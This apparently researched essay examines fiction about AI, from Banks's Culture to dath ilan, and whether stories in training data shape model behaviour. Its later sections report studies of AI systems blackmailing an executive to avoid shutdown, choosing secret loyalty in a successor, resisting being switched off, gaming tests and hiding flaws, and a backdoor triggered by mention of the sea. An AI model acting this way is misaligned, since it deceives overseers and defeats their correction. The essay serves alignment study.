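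Anyone can claim to have an open mind, so one way to test the reply is to ask what evidence would change the person's mind. A strict follower of Flamme has no answer, because she would interpret even eighty years of kindness from a demon as the demon waiting for its chance. Some arguments about AI come close to this when they discount good behaviour because a deceptive system would show it too. That reasoning can be correct for some kinds of evidence, such as polite conversation, without being correct for all of them.

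Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile. You stage a situation in which it appears able to seize power unobserved. A friendly system always behaves well, while a hostile one behaves well only if it recognises the staging, which is 50% likely. If the system passes, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 5%. If it passes five such tests, and a hostile system would have an independent 50% chance of recognising each one, the figure falls to about 0.3%. But a hostile system that can recognise one test may be able to recognise all five. In that case the four extra tests add no evidence, and the chance stays at about 5%. Someone who remains worried after many similar tests therefore isn't necessarily prejudiced, but they should be able to name a different kind of test, perhaps one that examines the system's internal workings, and say beforehand what result would reassure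 them.

Another way to test for prejudice is to imagine a human in the AI's place. Hanson is right that people seldom demand such complete loyalty from one another. But they do restrict what strangers can do with weapons, money and patients, and most would refuse to give any one person unlimited power, however pleasant they seemed. Refusing an AI the same power is consistent with this. People also have much less experience with AI than with other people, which justifies some extra caution at first. If someone still trusted an unknown human over an AI with a long, well-tested record, in a job where both could do the same damage, Hanson's explanation would start to look right.

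Allport's standard doesn't cover everything that is wrong with prejudice. People in power have often told others to wait until they proved themselves, while choosing the tests and failing to carry them out. Being willing to change your mind does little good if you never look for evidence. Someone who has heard only lies about a group may also hold an unjust belief while being open to changing their mind, because all the evidence they have supports it. People whose idea of AI comes mostly from films, or mostly from a charming chatbot, are in a similar position.

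How much a precaution would harm the AI also matters, if the AI can be harmed at all. Keeping a system away from a power grid would probably do the system little harm even if it has feelings, so fairly weak evidence of danger can justify it. Deliberately distressing a system to see how it reacts would need a much better reason, and the managers in *R.U.R.* didn't have one when they scrapped the robots that ground their teeth.

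## Whose culture do these stories carry into the future of AI?

In *R.U.R.*, human managers decide what robots may do. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks reversed this in his books about the Culture, a civilisation in which machines run almost everything and most people are glad of it. The heads of two leading AI companies have praised the Culture while describing the future they hope to build. But Banks wrote his own politics into the Culture, and his admirers don't always share them.

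### Life under the Minds

Banks published ten books about the Culture between 1987 and 2012. In the doctoral thesis *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman calls the Culture Banks's "personal utopia". Its people live in perfect health for about 400 years, mostly on enormous ships or on Orbitals, artificial rings that can hold tens of billions of people. Their glands release whatever drug they want. They don't use money, because there is enough of nearly everything. Superintelligent machines called Minds, which have personalities and a sense of humour, run each ship and Orbital.

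The Culture also has no written laws. Alan Jacobs explains in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) that a murderer stops getting invited to parties and is given a "slap-drone", a small robot that follows them everywhere to make sure they don't kill again.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), Jernau Morat Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored. He travels to the Empire of Azad, which chooses its rulers through a vast board game, also called Azad. On a night walk through the city, he sees how the empire treats the people at the bottom. Rotella considers this scene crucial in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (4)* (2024). After only two years of practice, Gurgeh beats opponents who have studied the game all their lives and meets the emperor in the final. He arranges his pieces much as the Culture arranges itself, with authority spread widely and nobody in charge.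 The emperor dies when a drone protecting Gurgeh deflects a shot, and the empire collapses, as the Culture's Minds had intended.

### "A winning strategy"

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, discusses this plot near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and democracy if all goes well. He writes that the Culture's principles are "not unlike" his own. In his view, Gurgeh's victory shows that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", even in a game that a ruthless society designed for itself.

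Banks invented Azad, a game in which players reveal their politics through their moves, and then decided that Gurgeh's politics would beat the emperor's. Someone who admired the emperor could have written the opposite ending. Readers can't test the result by playing the game themselves. *Fictional Games and Utopia* (2021), an article about Azad, notes that games invented for a story generally can't be played.

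Even within the story, Gurgeh's victory is poor evidence for the Culture's values, because his ability and the Minds' support could explain it. He is exceptionally talented, and the Minds selected him, manipulated him into going and sent a drone to protect him.

Amodei also cites a well-known post by Scott Alexander, which he says has the same thesis, that competition defeats itself and tends to lead to compassion and cooperation. He doesn't name the post, but his description fits "The Goddess of Everything Else" (2015), a fable in which a goddess persuades creatures to cooperate even though they were made to fight. If that is the one, he is using one fictional victory to support another. Alexander's more famous "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) comes close to the opposite view, that competition pushes people to sacrifice everything else they value.

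Amodei's best argument, which doesn't depend on fiction, is that intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with, and that their effects add up. Most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and it is then difficult to justify applying this only to their own children. Most also agree that people who attack others should be punished, which leads fairly easily to the idea that punishment should be consistent. Amodei believes that many small steps like these lead to the rule of law and democracy, "at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get us there faster.

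That claim has some historical support. Slavery was legal in much of the world for most of recorded history and is now illegal almost everywhere. But loyalty to one's own group and respect for authority are also durable intuitions, and rulers have built long-lived empires on them. Better-armed opponents can also defeat people who have the better argument. Earlier in the same essay, Amodei describes the struggle against authoritarian governments as a long fight in which "victory is not assured".

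Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament that is a better test than Azad, because he didn't know who would win. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. The result gives Amodei some support. But cooperation worked because the programs kept meeting and could retaliate. A government or company with a decisive lead in AI might never need anyone's cooperation again.

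In a footnote, Amodei admits to breaking his own rule against making the essay about science fiction. He calls the genre one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future, and regrets that it is so entangled with "a particular narrow subculture".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, treats the Culture more as a destination. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that he has called Banks's novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". A person can reasonably want such a future without claiming to know how to reach it. But by the time of the novels, the Culture is thousands of years old and its machines are already fond of people. Jacobs observes that no Mind in the novels ever harms a citizen, so Banks has assumed that alignment is solved, and readers won't learn from him how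 to solve it.

### An extra lion

Yudkowsky thinks *The Player of Games* "achieves greatness", but he wouldn't want to live in the Culture. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he compares it to Narnia, C. S. Lewis's fantasy world, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. Aslan could have managed without them, and Yudkowsky complains that "this story has an extra lion". He thinks the Minds spoil the Culture in the same way. A Mind can do anything a person can, better and faster, so people are no longer the main characters in their own history. They play very difficult games, but nothing lasting depends on who wins. They also don't seem to get more intelligent in 400 years, although Yudkowsky thinks they ought to grow into Minds themselves.

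He uses the novels to ask readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without superior beings around. An invented case is good enough for a question about what people want, so he isn't making the mistake he warned about in 2007 of using fiction to make predictions. He thinks the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no experiences, so that nobody creates a new kind of person who displaces us before we have decided whether we want that. Banks's novels can't help answer the technical question of whether anyone could build such a machine.

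Amodei is much less worried about being outclassed. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He is happy to spend a day getting faster at cycling up a mountain even though somebody else is far better at it, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. But being a worse cyclist than someone else is different from living in a world where nobody needs your help with anything serious. Retired people and heirs to fortunes would be better evidence about life in such a world than Gurgeh, though they still live among people who need things.

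One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* defended the Minds by arguing that people who seek glory and power keep wrecking human civilisations, and something has to stop them. The same reader thought that comparative advantage would give AIs an economic reason to keep people around. Under this principle, a country that is worse at producing everything can still gain by specialising and trading, and so can its more productive partner. Another reader answered that this fails if people and Minds compete for the same resources. If a Mind can make 1,000 widgets with the energy that a person needs to make one, anyone who wants widgets will give the energy to the Mind.

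Amodei similarly expects comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while, but thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer protects their jobs. People would then need whoever controls the machines, or the machines themselves, to choose to support them. The Minds in Banks's Culture novels make that choice because Banks wrote them as kind characters.

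### The Minds abroad

They are less kind to outsiders. Contact is the organisation that deals with other civilisations, and Special Circumstances is its secret service. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture had secretly interfered with the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system, to make them more equal. This caused a civil war in which billions died.

Jacobs wonders why the Minds didn't foresee this. He suggests that they are good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else. The Minds designed the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think, and Jacobs points out that Gurgeh starts to play "as the Culture" only after speaking Marain again for some time. On this reading, the values Gurgeh draws on to beat the emperor may be the Minds' as much as his own. Jacobs compares the Culture's foreign policy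 to that of George W. Bush, whom Banks despised, and concludes that a utopia without struggles of its own needs enemies elsewhere.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because novelists need conflict. Jacobs himself says that Contact appears in every Culture novel because that is where the stories are. A book about thirty billion contented people would be dull, so Banks wrote about the spies. This good-story bias can make a utopia look more sinister than it would be.

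Jacobs is more convincing about a concert in the same novel. Anyone on the Orbital could experience a flawless simulation, but people want to be there in person, and the stadium has limited seats. They start trading favours for seats, and some even agree to go camping with people they can't stand. The Mind remarks that they have reinvented money. The thought experiment works because it doesn't depend on a plot twist. The abundance that AI is promised to bring would have the same limit as the Orbital's, because however rich a society becomes, only one person can come first, and the person you love may not love you.

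### Socialism and its billionaire readers

Banks was a socialist, and nobody in the Culture owns a company, but his admirers include Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015, and Musk once called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks".

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan think the novels are useful to such readers. If benevolent superintelligence will one day give everyone a life of leisure, then lost jobs and concentrated power can look necessary but temporary. They also see Special Circumstances as a flattering model for an elite that breaks the rules for everybody's good. In their view, Banks treated both ideas with an irony that his admirers have missed.

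Admirers of the Culture leave a lot out. Amodei wants to arrive at liberal democracy and the rule of law, an odd goal to draw from a society without laws or an ordinary government. He considers a universal basic income, and an economy of AI systems that would give resources to people, but doesn't suggest that everyone should own the AI. Banks was frank that the Culture is unequal in another respect, describing people aboard its starships in an essay as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Anyone who holds up the Culture as a model should say which parts they mean.

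Boucher and McAvan have much less evidence about what the admirers believe. They infer that Musk sees himself as a superior intellect beyond ordinary morality partly because he named his family office after the novel *Excession*. They quote nobody who cites Special Circumstances to justify anything. They also change Amodei's argument by claiming he thinks the Culture's values win because AI cuts short competition and violence, when he argues in his essay that they win because people share certain moral intuitions and that AI only speeds up the process.

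People often love books whose politics they don't share, and many of Tolkien's readers don't want to restore a monarchy. Musk named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after ships in Banks's Culture novels, but he might have built the same platforms under other names. Showing that Banks influenced a decision about AI would require evidence like Reagan's question to General Vessey after watching *WarGames*.

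### Dath ilan's secret project

The Culture novels are set long after people have built superintelligences. Yudkowsky has written about dath ilan, a society that is still trying to build one safely. Its people resemble us but are more intelligent and far better at organising themselves. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* (2022), a forum post, collects passages from his fiction and other writing that suggest what they do about AI.

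A few generations before one of the stories takes place, the highest of the Keepers, whose job is to think about dangerous ideas, calls a secret meeting of legislators. She wants to slow or halt work on several technologies and to watch people much more closely. She also wants about a fifth of the world's most intelligent people to pretend to burn out or retire, then work on a secret project. She won't explain why, even to the 324 elected representatives, because the explanation might spread. The public hardly discusses advanced AI, although schools teach many of the ideas needed to understand its dangers.

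In another passage, a character says that people whose bodies are frozen at death have a 97% chance of eventually living again. According to the post, Yudkowsky confirmed that this means dath ilan would solve alignment in 97% of worlds. There is no record of similar civilisations to check that figure against. The characters trust it because Yudkowsky wrote the Keepers as superb forecasters. The figure does reflect his opinion that a careful enough civilisation could probably solve the problem.

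One of his characters sees that if the Keepers were corrupt, they could be steering the whole civilisation without anyone else knowing. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice an honest mistake. The nearest real precedent is probably the Manhattan Project, which employed well over 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb and still let in Soviet spies.

### Two ways to approach a singularity

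In *Insights from Dath Ilan*, a series of posts, Udell (2022) compares Yudkowsky's fictional world with the strategy game *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri* (1999). Brian Reynolds designed it after *Civilization II*, according to *Alpha Centauri* (2025), a history of the game. Factions with rival ideologies settle a distant planet, develop ever more powerful technology and use it to destroy each other. Late in the game they approach a singularity. The first faction to reach it will have the most influence over a superintelligence's values, so the others have a reason to attack that faction before it gets there.

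Udell had always pictured the future as something like this. The people of the fictional world dath ilan find war puzzling, because both sides could do better by signing an enforceable treaty and sharing what the fighting would have destroyed. He infers that war could end once people became somewhat better at bargaining, without any side conquering the rest. He also warns against modelling the future on familiar fiction, although he came to this view through less familiar fiction.

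The argument about bargaining works without either invented world. Suppose Alice is certain to defeat Bob and take 20 units of wealth from him, but a war would cost her 2 and him another 10. If they fight, she gains 18 and he loses 30. If he hands over the 20, she gains 20 and he loses 20, so both are better off.

Udell's readers gave the standard game theory reply that the two sides may not know each other's strength. Bob might have a secret way to disable Alice's computers. If he only says so, she may think he is bluffing, and if he proves it, she can fix the weakness. One reader worked out a version of this game in which Bob has such a secret half the time and an impartial arbitrator is available. Every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing only its own, still carried some chance of war.

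Cleverer negotiators might do better. Another reader suggested that two AIs could each agree to reveal their code only if the other did the same and promised not to exploit it. But somebody would still have to enforce the treaty once only one side had a superintelligence, and no one in the discussion explained how. Dath ilan largely avoids this problem by having a single world government, an option the United States and China don't have.

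### Stories from outside English

Most of the stories that come up in arguments about AI risk were written in English. The exceptions are old, like *R.U.R.*, or about something else, like Liu Cixin's novels about aliens. In the game *Alpha Centauri*, American designers imagined a Chinese faction leader, Chairman Yang, who runs an underground police state.

*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, covers AI in the stories and thought of places including Russia, Japan, Latin America, Africa and China. One of the oldest Chinese examples is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic. A craftsman shows King Mu an artificial man that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king is furious and wants to execute the craftsman, who is the only person in danger in the story. The craftsman quickly takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood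 and glue, and the king is delighted.

Bing Song argues that AI has caused less existential dread in China partly because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers don't set humans so far above the rest of nature. This may be part of the explanation, but claims about a whole civilisation's philosophy are hard to test. Rapid economic growth could also make people more hopeful about technology, and government control of the press can affect how much alarm people see. The Chinese researchers Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

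Research like this could help test the claim that fear of AI comes from fiction. If English-language films cause much of that fear, people who grew up with other stories should be less afraid, provided they are similar in other ways. But Hollywood has an audience almost everywhere, so people who grew up without its films are hard to find.

Max Harms's *Red Heart* (2025) is one of the few American stories set inside a Chinese AI project. In *AI 2027*, China is mostly a rival. Readers who spend hours with Harms's Chinese characters may find it harder to think of China as a single opponent with one plan. But Harms is American, and his characters think the way he imagines people in their position would. Praise from alignment researchers would be some evidence that he got the AI right, but Chinese engineers would be better judges of the characters and their setting.

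## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Some researchers worry that the models learn to behave like those machines. If they are right, fiction could make the fear of AI partly justified, although critics who trace that fear to fiction usually mean that it is unfounded.

The hypothesis has four steps:

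1. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To predict a story about a ship's computer, it has to learn what ships' computers tend to do in stories.
2. In post-training, developers train the model to answer people as a helpful AI assistant. On this account, they mostly select and adjust a character the model can already write.
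3. Developers can't prepare the assistant for every situation. In an unfamiliar one, the model falls back on what an AI would typically do in the text it learned from.
4. If the AIs in that text often lie or resist being switched off, the assistant becomes more likely to do the same.

Some of the AIs described in a model's training text are real. Besides fiction, the model learns from news reports, research papers and LessWrong posts about AI systems that deceive people.

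### Turner's warning and Amodei's

Alex Turner, who has credited HPMOR with bringing him into the field, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". Writing as TurnTrout (2025) in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, he was at least as concerned about non-fiction as about novels. His main example is a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals. A model that learns to predict the post may become more likely to adopt such goals. Turner wanted to avoid the "dark irony" of people creating evil AI because they had worried about it. He asked researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, after which an AI company would try the best ones on a large scale. He later told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

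Turner also quoted a passage about HAL 9000 that researchers had ranked as highly influential on one model's answer. A reader of his essay objected that he had left out the second-ranked passage, which suggested to the reader that the model understood self-preservation without any fictional machines. People in books and news reports also fight to stay alive, so a model trained without stories about HAL might still learn about self-preservation.

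In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI, Dario Amodei writes that models learn from many science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel, and that this "could inadvertently shape their priors or expectations about their own behavior" and so cause them to rebel. He also suggests that a model might take a moral idea too far and decide to exterminate humanity for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is.

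Amodei uses his examples to argue against the view that instrumental convergence makes power-seeking AI inevitable. He thinks models inherit a wide range of humanlike characters from text, so a model might seek power because it has the personality of an evil mastermind, not because it has worked out that power would be useful. This danger might be easier to prevent, since developers choose what a model learns from.

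### Training models on different accounts of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch and changing only what they learned about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest commercial systems. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

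The researchers trained four models. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, they removed most documents about AI, along with documents about sinister non-human minds such as HAL. They replaced the removed documents, about 9% of the web text, by repeating some of what remained. The other two models learned from ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of new documents, roughly 1% of the total, which the researchers had generated with other AI systems. One of these models was given documents in which AIs facing a temptation behave badly, and the other was given documents in which they behave well, often after considering the bad option.

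The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. They based one question on a passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 works on its own successor. The model has to choose between making its successor faithful to the developers' goals and making it secretly faithful to the model's own goals. The new documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

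The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model learned from | Main questions, before post-training | Main questions, after | Held-back questions, before | Held-back questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
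| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

The documents about good behaviour made by far the biggest difference, and their effect also appeared on the held-back questions. It persisted after post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the main questions, against 34% for the one trained with ordinary text.

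Removing text about AI helped less, and the result is harder to interpret. A model that has learned almost nothing about AI may behave better more because it has learned less about why an AI would want to avoid being shut down than because it has better intentions. On a personality test, this model scored worse on traits such as psychopathy than the model trained on ordinary text, probably because it was closer to guessing.

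The results for the bad documents fit the hypothesis least well. These documents raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 45% to 51% on the main questions and had no effect on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more examples of bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the results were closer to what Turner feared. Those models chose the misaligned action 67% to 74% of the time on the main questions before post-training, and 47% to 48% afterwards. The researchers can't fully explain why the timing matters so much.

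They trained each version only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. The gap between 45% and 9% is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance variation between runs, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be. The models also only had to pick A or B, which is weak evidence of what they would do if they could act.

### Anthropic's stories for Claude

Anthropic's researchers started from a model that had misbehaved in a 2025 test. They had given AI models control of the email at an invented company, where an executive was about to shut the AI down and the emails revealed that he was having an affair. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time.

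In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the misbehaviour or had failed to remove a tendency left over from pretraining. They concluded it was mostly the second. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, while the test let it act on its own using software tools. When they repeated a small version of that training, the misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which may mean its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

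They argue that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, having "most likely learned" what to expect of AIs from science fiction. This is plausible for the blackmail test in particular, because the researchers supplied a villain's secret and a deadline, the kind of input Gefter asked about in her essay on frightening chatbot stories.

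They then tried to change those expectations with model-written stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, made up of such stories and documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

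In another comparison, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the documents. Many showed an AI staying calm and setting boundaries in ordinary difficult conversations, and narrated what it was thinking. Misbehaviour was 1.3 to 3 times lower than with the documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on good mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well. The stories also added about 30 million tokens, and the researchers believe larger collections generally work better, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra text.

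### Was it the fiction?

The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) goes further than the research supports. Kutasov and colleagues tested a remedy, and a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. They didn't train a version of Claude without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail. Training without stories also worked very well. Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives a user careful advice about an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour about as much as a far larger set of examples closely modelled on the tests.

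Anthropic also described the cause in more than one way. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description would cover a good deal of AI safety research, including some by Anthropic.

Tice and colleagues didn't separate fiction from nonfiction in their main experiment. Their filter removed both novels and research papers, and the documents they added included science-fiction passages and film plots as well as news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. The experiment is good evidence that what a model learns about AI affects its answers, but we can't tell from the results how much of the effect came from fiction.

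A smaller experiment in the same paper tested fiction by itself, but only hopeful fiction. The researchers rewrote out-of-copyright books to include a kind and dependable AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn gets an AI companion. They also tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified only by an invented symbol, and then told the model that it was that being. Both kinds of story were much less effective than the documents from the main experiment.

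This doesn't show that fiction is a weak influence, because the documents were about the same dangerous situations as the test questions, while the stories mostly weren't, and much of a novel is about scenery and other characters. Tice and colleagues mention both explanations, and add that models this small may be unable to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a question about deceiving their developers. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because its models are more capable and the stories explain the AI's reasoning.

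Researchers could test how much fiction about rebellious machines affects AI behavior by comparing two models, one trained without fiction about AI and the other without an equal amount of non-fiction about AI. They could also keep the plots but make the rebels human. If a model whose training text contained only human rebels still resisted being switched off, the cause would be what people have written about themselves.

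### Later training, larger models and rewards

Post-training might make all this unimportant. Tice and colleagues gave their questions to two models of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, neither of which had been trained on the new documents. Both chose the misaligned action about 13% of the time on the main questions, almost the same as the best model in the table, so developers can evidently get low rates in other ways. The post-training in the experiment was simpler than what leading companies use, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests rather than an AI's own ambitions.

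However, the effects of post-training can wear off. An earlier forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless material made models drift back towards their behaviour before post-training. Anthropic's results also suggest that the benefits of better initial behaviour last. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, and the versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead. But they used only exercises meant to make the model harmless. Companies also reward their models for finishing difficult tasks, which could undermine that good behaviour.

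Nobody has repeated the pretraining experiment on a model as large as the leading ones. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining has more influence on larger models, which would mean their results underestimate the effect in those models. One of Turner's readers expected this influence to shrink in very advanced AI. The reader thought a bias picked up from text might matter for the first systems slightly more capable than people, but a much more capable system would discover the advantages of deception for itself.

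Turner replied that this missed his point. He was worried that text asserting that AIs deceive people would make a model more inclined to do it. He wasn't trying to keep AI ignorant of deception, because a model could understand deception without being inclined to deceive, just as a person can know how to lie without being a liar. That distinction answers the objection for systems whose character comes mainly from text, but it doesn't help much if a system seeks power because it has worked out that power is useful.

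Rewards may also explain more of the misbehaviour people see than stories do. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that write programs to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem, or play down flaws in their work. This behaviour is more like a student cheating in an exam than like Skynet. The attack on Hugging Face also fits this explanation better, since few fictional villains are motivated by test scores. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their stories would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

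The two explanations can work together, though. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided it must be, in his words, a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways. When the researchers changed the instructions to invite cheating, the wider misbehaviour went away. If Amodei's interpretation is right, rewards produced the cheating, and ideas about what sort of character cheats, drawn from text, produced the wider misbehaviour.

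### Filter the text, add to it, or leave it alone?

Companies could remove stories and articles about dangerous AI from their training text. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, gives this idea its best experimental support, but one of the researchers said in a discussion of the paper that they didn't expect to recommend it. A model that had never learned about misaligned AI would be less useful for alignment research and would give governments and the public worse advice about the risks. Adding examples of AI behaving well also worked much better than removing text about dangerous AI. The researchers still see a case for removing some narrow material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model work out when nobody is watching.

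Adding text is also fairly practical. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only near the end of pretraining, and their models lost two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability. A team called Hyperstition supplied the researchers with hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI, written for this purpose. One of Turner's readers suggested giving more weight in training to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

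Training on good examples might hide a problem without removing it. The researcher Owain Evans has found, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, that models can look almost entirely aligned after such training and still misbehave in settings that resemble the original bad training. In one experiment, he trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and ordinary recipes, and it behaved normally until someone mentioned the sea. A model trained on thousands of stories about resisting temptation could likewise do well in any test that resembles those stories and still misbehave elsewhere.

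Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in its test. But it had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, which may improve test results without improving behavior elsewhere to the same degree. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. This concern applies less to the stories because they weren't about blackmail.

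### Should writers hold back?

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose story about a treacherous AI, *AI 2027*, came out a month later, was the first to reply to Turner's essay. He agreed with it but wanted it to say clearly that people should keep discussing how AI could go wrong, and that the intervention should happen in training. Turner at first thought this was too defensive, but then added a note saying that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence wouldn't make a noticeable difference among trillions of tokens of training data.

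The 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AI in the pretraining experiment were equivalent to about 42,000 novels, assuming a 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens. Adding them throughout pretraining raised the share of misaligned answers by at most six percentage points, and the increase disappeared after post-training. A much smaller amount did more harm when added at the end, but the company training the model chooses that data. A novelist who gives up a plot about a rebellious computer is therefore very unlikely to make any AI system safer, and any good the book might have done is lost.

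Another of Turner's readers argued that the warnings were worth writing even if such text is dangerous. If ordinary human writing can make an AI misaligned, people need to know that to train AI differently, and they can't find out without discussing it. The reader added that silence would be better only if human writing were perfectly safe apart from the passages about misaligned AI, and that it is too late because *2001* already exists. The reader treats the danger as all or nothing, but if the effect grows with the amount of text, another million pages could still make things worse.

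A third reader thought that people who write about misaligned AI online should at least try to keep their writing out of training data, for example with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated programs should not copy. The file is easy to add, but the programs can ignore it.
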